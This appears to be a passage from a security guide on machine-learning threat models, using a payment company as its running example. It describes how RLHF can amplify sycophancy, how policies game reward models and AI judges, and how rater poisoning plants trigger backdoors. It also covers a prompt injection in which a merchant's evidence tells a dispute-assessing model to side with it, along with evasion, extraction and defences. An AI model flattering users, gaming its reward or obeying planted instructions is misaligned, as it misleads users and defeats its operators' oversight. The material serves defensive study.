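The arithmetic above shows how training can amplify a slight preference for agreement. If users prefer an agreeable answer to a frank one 55% of the time, the reward gap is only 0.20. With λ = 0.1 and two initially equally likely answers, the policy would give the agreeable one 88% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the general case and, as summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), finds that the direction of the change depends on whether agreement and learned reward rise together in the starting model's answers.

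OpenAI's account does not prove that the votes alone caused the problem. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, and in some cases the model's memory of earlier chats made the flattery worse. None of the tests required for launch measured flattery. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add such a test and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

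A habit learned from a faulty reward can also spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

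### Optimising too far

A reward model trained on honest choices is still only an approximation, and a policy can exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised answers to score well on those models, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

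With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. α reflects the early gains and β the growing loss from the reward model's errors. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and falls as n increases further.

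In these experiments, a KL penalty worked only like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, so removing the separate reward model does not remove the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons, M. In their simplified model, the true improvement cannot exceed

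σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is how much the answers vary in quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The formula implies that developers should let K grow only with the logarithm of M. If p is 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raises the limit that the data sets on improvement by just 37%.

Results from experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons matched this slow growth well, even when about a third of the labels were wrong at random. But another large reward model supplied the labels, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. Random mistakes are also easier to average out than an attacker's deliberate ones.

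### Checking and limiting raters

A company can check a contractor's ratings by asking a second person to repeat some of the comparisons, but honest people often disagree too. Suppose a contractor makes 1,000 choices, 200 of them false, and the company rechecks 20 at random. About four of those will be false. If honest raters disagree with each other 25% of the time and always reject the false choices, the company will see about eight disagreements, compared with about five for an honest contractor. About one honest contractor in ten would have eight or more by chance.

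Removing raters who seem unreliable can also change whose values the learned reward reflects. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), less consistent raters judged content as less harmful. Using only the more consistent raters changed the majority label for 17 prompts.

Labels still need checking even when the training method tolerates noisy ones. One such method, rDPO, reduced the average attack effect in PoisonBench only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a method that also learns which choices are likely to be wrong, but the method is guaranteed to learn quickly only if the reward model or policy is accurate at the start.

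**Limits per rater.** If each rater in the Rando and Tramèr experiment could contribute at most 40 comparisons, it would take six dishonest raters to corrupt the reward model with 212 comparisons, and 54 to poison 5% of the data. A limit works when the company knows its reviewers, but one person can open many accounts on a public app. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for sudden surges of praise for behaviour that would normally lead to a refusal.

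A limit does not stop raters from exaggerating their preferences. A rater who slightly prefers one kind of answer can choose it every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that raters generally benefit from overstating a preference under ordinary RLHF. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests combining ratings with voting rules that are harder to manipulate.

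**Separate roles.** Rando and Tramèr mention that one person could write a prompt and another rank the answers. If 5% of the people are dishonest and the company pairs writers with raters at random, only 0.25% of the comparisons will have both a dishonest writer and a dishonest rater. Honest raters will also judge most of the prompts that contain the trigger, which trains the reward model to ignore the trigger.

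**Held-out raters.** The company can reserve some people's ratings for testing and stop training when those people start rating the answers lower. This guards against over-optimisation but not against backdoors. The held-out raters should be different kinds of people from those whose ratings train the model, since OpenAI did not detect GPT-4o's flattery in its trial with ordinary users.

### AI raters

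Developers can replace human raters with another language model, called a judge. This removes the dishonest contractor but makes every label depend on one system. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

score = true reward + bias + random noise

Averaging many scores reduces noise but doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as higher scores for long answers, and the policy can learn to exploit that bias. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge scored answers to school maths problems. The policy learned to add unnecessary brackets and web-page tags, and its score kept rising after its accuracy peaked. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this, a more encouraging result than that of Gao and colleagues.

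Training can exploit a flaw in a judge only if the policy sometimes produces the answers that the judge overrates. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measured the judge's flaws and how often the policy produced such answers, both before training, and found that together they predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first. A more accurate judge was not always safer. One model failed many direct tests but was not exploited in earlier training runs, while a more accurate judge built from it was exploited.

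*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) offers a partial remedy, in which models learn to debate before a weaker judge. The payment company would still have to list the judge's supplier and whoever writes the judge's instructions among those who can change the learning signal. It would be safer to use an AI judge as a second opinion and keep some human ratings for comparison.

### The threat-model entry for the dispute assessor

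An attack with a trigger phrase requires merchants and reviewers to cooperate, because merchants write the sales descriptions and reviewers rate the assessments. Assigning disputes to reviewers at random would make such an attack harder.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signal | 40,000 choices between pairs of assessments, and the reward model trained on them |
| Who can change it | A contractor who rates assessments and works with a merchant, who puts a chosen phrase in its sales descriptions |
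| Attack budget | 200 to 2,000 choices: 0.5% to 5% of the total, and up to 100% of those with the phrase |
| Attacker's goal | Integrity: the model sides with the merchant whenever the phrase appears |
| Visible symptom | Second reviewers often disagree with the contractor about disputes that contain the phrase; the reward model's accuracy on other disputes does not change |
| Test | In copies of the data, reverse 50, 200, 800 and 2,000 choices on disputes that contain a harmless test phrase. Measure the effect on the reward model and on the final model separately. Repeat with 20 poisoned fine-tuning examples, and again with disputes assigned to reviewers at random |

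## Attacks on the finished model

A thief who cannot tamper with the payment company's labels, unlabelled data or rewards can still attack the trained model. Some attackers change the model's input, and others use its outputs to learn something the company wants to keep private. A backdoor requires access to both the training and the later input. The learning method matters less for attacks on the finished model than for poisoning, but it still matters for some of them.

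| Attack | Does the learning method matter? |
|---|---|
| Evasion | Little, although extra unlabelled data can strengthen the defence |
| Flaw in a shared encoder | Indirectly: the cause is sharing, and self-supervised encoders are the ones developers share most |
| Errors that build up over many steps | Yes: they affect models that make a sequence of decisions, which usually means policies |
| Membership inference and training-data extraction | Yes: the method affects what the model can leak |
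| Model extraction | Little: the attacker mainly needs answers from the model |
| Prompt injection | Little: any model that follows written instructions is exposed |

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a linear model. Suppose the fraud filter calculates a score from 1,000 features of a payment,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

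and declines the payment if s is above zero. Every weight has size 0.1, some positive and some negative. The thief lowers each feature that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each feature that has a negative weight by 0.01. All 1,000 changes push the score the same way, so it falls by

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

A fraudulent payment that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4 and passes, although no feature moved by more than 0.01. Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, typically moving the score by only about 0.03 (0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000).

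The calculation never mentions labels. An anomaly detector or a reinforcement learning agent that adds up weighted features has the same weakness. (With clustering, there is a finished model to evade only if the company uses the clusters to judge new payments.)

A thief rarely controls every feature. One who controls only 30 of the 1,000 can move the score by 0.03 by shifting each by 0.01, and would need to shift each by about 0.33 to move the score by 1.0. The attack budget for evasion should therefore record how many features the attacker can change and how far.

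### Attacks with gradients and attacks with queries

In a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. It gives the direction in which each feature should move to increase the model's loss J. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) describes projected gradient descent as a multi-step version of this attack. It takes several smaller steps and pulls the result back within the permitted distance after each one.

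The linear argument does not fully explain why neural networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly between an ordinary input and its adversarial version than in a random direction.

A thief who cannot see the gradient can estimate it. If the thief can see the filter's score, they can change one feature at a time and measure how the score changes, which takes about 1,000 queries per step for 1,000 features. If they can see only "approved" or "declined", they can start with one approved payment and one declined payment and repeatedly test the midpoint to find the boundary between them. But every query is a real payment, and the thief may lose a card whenever a payment is declined.

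Training a surrogate model avoids most of those queries, because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. When Goodfellow and colleagues designed examples against a defended network, an undefended network misclassified 40.9% of them.

### Adversarial training and its cost

That defence was adversarial training, which searches for parameters that work well even on the worst permitted change δ to each input:

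minimise over θ the average of max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all δ no larger than ε

The training procedure attacks the current model, adds the altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels, and repeats this as the model changes. This training cut the error rate on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%.

A weak attack makes any defence look good, so researchers need a common test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, a fixed combination of white-box and black-box attacks. On its main CIFAR-10 list, the attack may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly. The list looked like this in April 2026:

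| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Best adversarially trained model, from a 2024 paper | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Even the best model failed on more than a quarter of the images. Four published defences scored below 2%. A fixed test can also miss weaknesses, so *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites attacks tailored to each defence. Such attacks reduced one model's score from 75.28% to 73.10%, which dropped it from first place.

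In the table, the defence lowers ordinary accuracy by only about one point, but the standard model there is far from the best available, which reaches 99.5%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Among those that could be compared with an ordinary model of exactly the same design, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the data set and the permitted change. A fraud filter that lost that much accuracy could decline many more honest customers.

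The learning method can also affect evasion. In the earlier experiment, reinforcement learning disrupted gradient attacks, but models trained this way might still fail against an attack that does not use gradients.

### What extra unlabelled data adds

A model is robust if its answer stays the same when the input changes slightly, and engineers can train for that without knowing the right answer. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled CIFAR-10 images, used it to give pseudo-labels to 500,000 more images, and ran adversarial training on all the images.

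| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial training, with 500,000 unlabelled images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training, with the same unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0% |

The last row shows that the unlabelled images gave protection only when the training also used adversarial examples. On photographs of house numbers, 531,000 extra unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and giving the model their true labels added at most one more point.

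The gain from extra data has held up under stronger attacks. RobustBench now lists the model by Carmon and colleagues at 59.53%, not 62.5%, but it also has a cleaner comparison from a 2020 paper, in which the same network design reached 65.87% with extra data and 57.14% without.

Learning from more unchecked payments could therefore make the semi-supervised fraud filter harder to evade. But an attacker can also plant payments among them to start Carlini's chain of pseudo-labels. The company should test the filter against both evasion and poisoning before it adds the data.

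### One flaw in many systems

An encoder is a network that produces embeddings for other programs to use. The payment company might build three systems on one downloaded encoder: a fraud filter, a dispute assessor and a check on new merchants. Each adds its own small classifier, g, to the shared encoder, f.

Suppose an attacker finds an input x′ with the same embedding as a harmless input t. Then f(x′) = f(t), and so

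g(f(x′)) = g(f(t)) for every g

All three systems classify x′ as harmless, however carefully the company trained each classifier. An approximate match between embeddings can be enough, because a linear classifier with weights u gives x′ and t scores that differ by at most ‖u‖ × ‖f(x′) − f(t)‖. With a weight norm of 5 and embeddings 0.02 apart, the scores differ by at most 0.1. If the encoder is public, the attacker can do all this on a private computer without sending the company any queries.

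The same calculation applies to an encoder trained on labels. Self-supervised encoders carry more of this risk only because so many products reuse them.

Fine-tuning can break the match, as it did when Shafahi and colleagues retrained a whole network. Inherited flaws are therefore most likely when the company leaves the encoder unchanged. If two systems share an encoder, one input could fool both, so the company should not use one as a safety check on the other.

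### Why a policy's errors compound

A classifier that makes a mistake on one payment starts afresh on the next. A policy's mistake changes what it sees afterwards. Suppose the fraud agent handles 100 fraudulent payments on one account and has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each. If the mistakes are independent, it approves one on average. But an approved payment becomes part of the account's history. If the first mistake makes all later fraud on the account look normal, the expected number is

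100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

An attacker can deliberately cause a trained agent to make mistakes by altering its inputs. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used the fast gradient sign method to make very small changes to the screens that Atari-playing agents saw. These changes greatly reduced the scores of agents trained with three different algorithms.

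Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that altering about a quarter of the screens an agent sees did as much damage as altering all of them. The attacker alters a screen only when the agent strongly prefers one action over the others, since a mistake probably matters most then.

Both attacks require someone to alter what the agent observes. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker only the powers of an ordinary opponent. They trained an opponent against a fixed victim in simulated contests between humanoid robots. In one game, the opponent was supposed to block a runner, but it learned to fall to the ground in odd positions, and the runner often fell over too. This attack is the closest parallel to what a thief could do, since a thief also cannot edit the fraud agent's observations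 and can only make payments.

Those robots were not very capable, so more skilled agents might not have had the same weakness.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest public Go program. In this board game, players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo combines a neural network trained by playing against itself with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

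Wang and colleagues trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. A simple rule against early passes stopped this attack completely.

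A second adversary, trained against the patched program, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, already superhuman | 97.3% |
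| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Searching 10 million positions can take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary learned to beat this kind of program without learning to play Go well, and it loses to human amateurs.

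One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

Without such a trick, the best human players still need a head start to beat KataGo. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to beat it in an official game, with a two-stone head start, according to Cheon (2026) in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*. Kwon (2026) reported in the same newspaper that Shin lost the first game of the series and won the other two.

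### What the Go defences achieved

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained the ring attack. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that searched only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

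*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly.

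| Defence | Best results by newly trained attackers |
|---|---|
| More training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits; 91% at 512 visits with a different trick |
| The same, with newer attacks added, to May 2024 | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defence, beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Stopping a known attack took few resources, but the defended programs failed against attackers who could keep training, and most of the successful attacks were new versions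 of the ring attack.

Wang and colleagues had hoped that training against an opponent would bring robustness. Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program meets only opponents with its own blind spots. But a network can have the weakness without self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks by supervised learning on a million human games. On 24 recorded games with the ring attack, the convolutional network had an attack probability of 70.44%. A mixture of convolutional and transformer layers reduced this to 23.91%, although the test did not include a new attacker trained against the mixture.

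KataGo has since gained transformer networks of its own. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement by a Go analysis service, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but that does not establish whether the ring attack still works. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with the program's creator, lists circular groups among the things that are still difficult for Go programs.

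### What a finished model can leak

Besides membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data, two attacks target confidentiality:

- **Model extraction** uses a model's answers to copy its parameters or behaviour.
- **Training-data extraction** recovers the content of training records.

A supervised model can leak its training **labels** through its confidence, because it often fits its training examples more closely than new ones. An attacker can guess that (x, y) was in the training data if the loss ℓ(f(x), y) is unusually low. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2022) refined this attack by comparing the loss with the losses of models trained with and without the record. On CIFAR-10, the refined attack identified about 8% of training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. For the payment company, even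 a few correct guesses could reveal who had been the subject of a fraud investigation.

**Memorised text** can leak word for word from language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of ChatGPT's training data with about $200 of queries. Membership inference is harder with language models, partly because each passage usually appears only a few times in training. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found that even strong attacks scored below 0.7 in practical settings, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. A model that resists membership inference may still be vulnerable to extraction, since an attacker may need only the few passages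 the model has memorised.

**Learned policies** can reveal the environment the agent trained in. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) reconstructed the floor plans of simple maps from the behaviour of agents trained to navigate them, with an average recovery rate of about 96%. A thief who watched the fraud agent's decisions might similarly work out which shops it treats as low-risk and how many small payments an account must make before the agent approves a larger one.

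Model extraction depends more on what the model returns than on how it learned. If the linear fraud filter returns its exact score, each query gives one equation in the 1,000 weights and the constant b, so 1,001 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model. If it returns only "approved" or "declined", the attacker needs many more queries. Large models are harder to copy in full, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one complete layer of each of two OpenAI models for less than $20. A copy also helps with evasion, because the attacker can calculate its gradients.

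### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them. The attacker doesn't change the training data or the model. For example, if a language model assesses disputes, a merchant could add a sentence to its evidence telling the model to decide in the merchant's favour.

Training affects how readily a model follows such text, but the learning method alone does not explain the attack. The model receives its owner's instructions and the merchant's evidence as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. The damage depends on what the system lets the model do. An assessor that only recommends a decision can do less harm than one that can issue refunds.

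### The threat-model entries for the finished fraud filter

These entries cover the supervised filter. No attacker changes its learning signal, so the second field records who can send it inputs. The figures are invented.

| Field | Evasion | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | None; training has finished | None; training has finished |
| Who can change it | Nobody changes the signal; a thief with stolen cards chooses the payments | Nobody changes the signal; a merchant sees the filter's score for each of its sales |
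| Attack budget | 30 of 1,000 features (3%) and 200 attempted payments | 1,001 to 100,000 scored payments: up to 10% of a day's 1,000,000 |
| Attacker's goal | Integrity: a stolen-card payment passes | Confidentiality: a working copy of the filter, perhaps for later evasion |
| Visible symptom | Several declined payments that differ only slightly, followed by an approved one | One merchant sends payments that change one feature at a time |
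| Test | Let a simulated thief change 10, 30 and 100 features, with 20, 200 and 2,000 attempts. Measure how much known fraud passes. After adding a defence, let the thief start again with full knowledge of it | Train copies on 1,001, 10,000 and 100,000 answers, once with exact scores and once with only "approved" or "declined". Measure how often each copy agrees with the filter, and how often fraud designed against the copy passes the original |

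## Testing the threat model and choosing defences

The payment company now has ten threat-model entries and can't work on all of them at once. It has to decide which threats matter most, test that decision and then choose defences.

### Ranking the threats

A simplified version of FRAME, the scoring method by Shapira and colleagues, provides a first ranking by multiplying scores for access, chance of success and damage. Suppose the company guesses:

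- Contractor's false labels: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24
- Rival's false disputes: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.135
- Backdoor in a downloaded language model: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054

The contractor's attack ranks first, but if a test shows that it succeeds only 10% of the time, its score drops to 0.04 and it ranks last. The company should therefore start by testing the guesses that could change the order. It should also enter a zero only for access that is impossible, because a single zero removes an attack from the list.

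FRAME's published success rates are a weak substitute for such tests. A language model extracted them from research papers, and when Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of the records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8.

### Published attack budgets

The table collects budgets from the earlier sections.

| Learning method | Study | Share poisoned | Number poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
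| Supervised, false labels | Dahme | 0.5% | 48 labels | 95.7% of trucks classified as cars |
| Supervised, correct labels | *Checkerboard* | 0.04% | 20 images | Backdoor worked 95.72% of the time |
| Semi-supervised | Carlini | 0.1% | About 50 images | 7 of 8 attacks succeeded |
| Clustering | Biggio and colleagues | 0.2% | About 2 images | 3 clusters became 100 |
| Anomaly detection | Kloft and Laskov | 5% to 15% of new traffic | Depends on the detector's memory | Attack accepted as normal |
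| Image-text pre-training | Carlini and Terzis | 0.0001% | 3 pairs | Chosen picture misclassified 40% of the time |
| Language pre-training | Souly and colleagues | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens | 250 documents | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Language pre-training, agent | Hu and colleagues | 0.1% | About 500,000 documents | Harmful command on 92.7% of prompts, in 32 attempts each |
| Reinforcement learning, games | Kiourti and colleagues | 0.025% | 20,000 states | Backdoor worked at least 99% of the time |
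| Reinforcement learning, automatic grader | Guo and colleagues | 1.5% to 2.5% | 200 tasks | Harmful answers to 60% to 76% of requests |
| Human ratings | Rando and Tramèr | 5% | About 2,100 choices | Backdoor in the final model |

The clustering and agent attacks were tested under different conditions, so their results don't show that clustering is 250,000 times easier to attack. The clustering attacker knew everything about a set of 990 images and only had to break up the groups, while the agent's attacker had to make it run a particular command after several further stages of training. The success measures also differ, since most of the other rates allow one attempt instead of 32.

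The units used to measure poisoning are not equivalent either. A poisoned document can contain more than a thousand tokens, while a label is a single word. In reinforcement learning, *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes attackers who poison only the states that most influence the policy, so 100 well-chosen states may have more effect than 1,000 random ones. Fendley and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models, note that "poison rate" can mean a share of the training data or a share of the training steps.

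Whether the share or the number of poisoned examples better predicts an attack's success depends on the method. The number was the better predictor in language pre-training, and the share was better for the anomaly detector. For false labels, the poisoned share of the targeted class matters more than either. Even in language pre-training, the number needed is only approximately constant. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples into each training batch, the attack needed more of them in total, perhaps because the model learns a backdoor over a series of training steps. The company can use the table to choose a range of budgets to test, but not to rank its four fraud systems.

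### How many records a person would have to check

If a share p of the records is poisoned, the chance that n random checks include at least one poisoned record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned example, a random sample must contain at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) examples, where p is the fraction of the data that is poisoned. This is roughly 3/p when p is small. If 1% of the data is poisoned, the sample needs 299 examples, which takes about five hours to check at one minute each. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, it needs about 1.2 million, which would take about ten people a year to check at the same rate.

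The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every poisoned record they check. A reviewer who recognises only half needs to check about twice as many records, and checking cannot find poisoned records that look exactly like clean ones.

| What the reviewer checks | Share poisoned | Checks needed | Would a reviewer recognise the poison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud labels | 40 of 100,000 (0.04%) | About 7,500 | Usually, by investigating the payment again |
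| Unlabelled payments | 1,000 of 1,000,000 (0.1%) | About 3,000 | Rarely, because each payment looks ordinary |
| Human ratings | 5% | 59 | Not from one case, because honest raters also disagree |
| Tasks for an automatic grader | 2% | 149 | Often, if the trigger is a long set of instructions |
| Web documents | 250 of 100 million | About 1.2 million | Gibberish, yes; a false statement in normal prose, rarely |

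Human review can therefore be a main defence for labels, demonstrations and graded tasks, and it can support other checks on ratings, but it cannot protect unlabelled payments or web text.

Reviewers need fewer checks if they sample each contributor separately. If the dishonest contractor supplied 2,000 of the 100,000 labels, the 40 false ones are 2% of that contractor's work, and 149 checks are enough. Checking 149 labels from each of 20 contractors takes 2,980 checks, less than half the number needed when sampling from the whole set.

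Using a language model instead of human reviewers saves time, but the model may miss poisoned data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied Poison Fountain, a public service that feeds text and code with deliberate errors to the programs that collect training data. Three people who looked for errors in a sample had an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Six language models given the same instructions scored only 0.16 to 0.57 for agreement with the people's verdicts.

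### Planting known poison

The company can measure an attack by carrying out a harmless version of it:

1. Copy the whole pipeline, including the data filters and every later stage of training, and isolate the copy.
2. Set a threshold for action before seeing any results.
3. Add harmless poison at several budgets, at the point where the real attacker would add it. Poison planted after the filters would exaggerate the risk.
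4. Train several models at each budget, and several without poison.
5. Measure the attack success rate and the clean accuracy (accuracy on normal inputs) separately.
6. Add the defence and repeat.
7. Repeat again with a tester who knows the defence and tries to get around it.

Costs can determine the threshold. Suppose fraud attempts at one merchant are worth $400,000 a year, the company estimates a 25% chance of an attack, and a second check on the labels costs $20,000 a year. If an attack lets an extra share s of the fraud through, the expected loss is 0.25 × $400,000 × s, or $100,000 × s. The company should pay for the check if the test shows that s is above 20%.

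A few failed attacks are weak evidence that a model is secure. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 14%. Being 95% confident that the rate is below 1% requires 299 independent failures in a row. The attempts must also cover several trained models, because a single training run may have happened to go badly for the attacker.

**Clean accuracy cannot show that a model has no backdoor.** Guo and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on programming tasks with and without poison. The poisoned model scored 33.2% on normal programming problems, slightly above the clean model's 32.4%, but it gave harmful answers to 76.3% of requests with the trigger, compared with 11.4% for the clean model. Clean accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on a small group of inputs, such as one merchant's payments. It is useful for detecting attacks that ruin the whole model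 and for measuring how much accuracy a defence sacrifices.

Guessing triggers may not help either. Souly and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with phrases similar to the real trigger, and the models mostly behaved normally, so a tester who guessed almost the right phrase could still conclude the model was safe.

**Testing against an attacker who knows the defence** often changes the result. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a detector that uses a fixed harmful request, the probe, to check whether a user's input contains a trigger. An attacker who knew the probe could train the model to keep refusing it even with the trigger present. The detector's score then fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers reply that a defender can keep the probe secret and change it at random. That is a fair answer under the rule that allows small, replaceable secrets, provided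 the company actually changes the probe.

Some defences work even against attacks designed to evade them. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests a defence that relies on models learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones, against an attacker who designed poison that the model would learn slowly. The attack worked 99.99% of the time without the defence and never with it, and clean accuracy rose from 88.23% to 94.49%. The test used one network and one set of small photographs, so the company would still need to repeat it on payments.

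The test also needs an unprotected model for comparison. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) found that some defences left a model performing worse than no defence, even though the attacker did not know which defence the victim used. Before adopting a published defence, the company can check whether researchers tested it against an attacker who knew the defence, which poisoning rates they used and whether they measured performance on clean data. *SoK*, the 2025 review of backdoor defences, records these details for the studies it covers.

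### Matching defences to signals

**Provenance records** show where each training example came from. They matter most for web data, because filters mainly judge how a document looks. Zhang and colleagues found errors in 66.5% of the code they checked by hand from the Poison Fountain service. StarCoder2, a public filter for training code, accepted 93.6% of the service's code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. They did not train a model on the service's code, so its effect on a finished model is unknown.

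They suggest using public posts that name poisoning sites to decide which sources to distrust, but a list built from those posts would have large gaps. Common Crawl had stored 4,917 distinct documents from the tools they studied, and 88.5% came from two sites that no post in their data had named. Those two sites belong to the developer of a tool whose pages mostly fail text filters anyway, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

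Graf and colleagues propose removing readers' comments before training. Few pages have comments, so a developer would lose little text, but the researchers did not measure how this affects a model's quality.

**Contributor limits** suit any data that many people can add to, such as payments, disputes, ratings and web pages. With a limit of ten documents per website, an attacker who needs 250 documents needs 25 websites. The limits also exclude honest data from large contributors. A limit of ten documents would discard most of an encyclopedia, so the developer would need exceptions for trusted sources, and an attacker would then try to exploit those exceptions.

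**Trusted held-out data** lets the company check labels and models against examples the attacker could not change. A separate model that was not trained on the suspect labels can serve the same purpose, as in Dey and Islam's check for false labels. The main drawback is the expert time required, because different people must label the trusted set and the training set.

**Separate control of graders** means that nobody who supplies tasks or trains the model can change how it is scored. This protects reward code, automatic tests and simulations. It would not have stopped the attack by Guo and colleagues, which needed only poisoned tasks.

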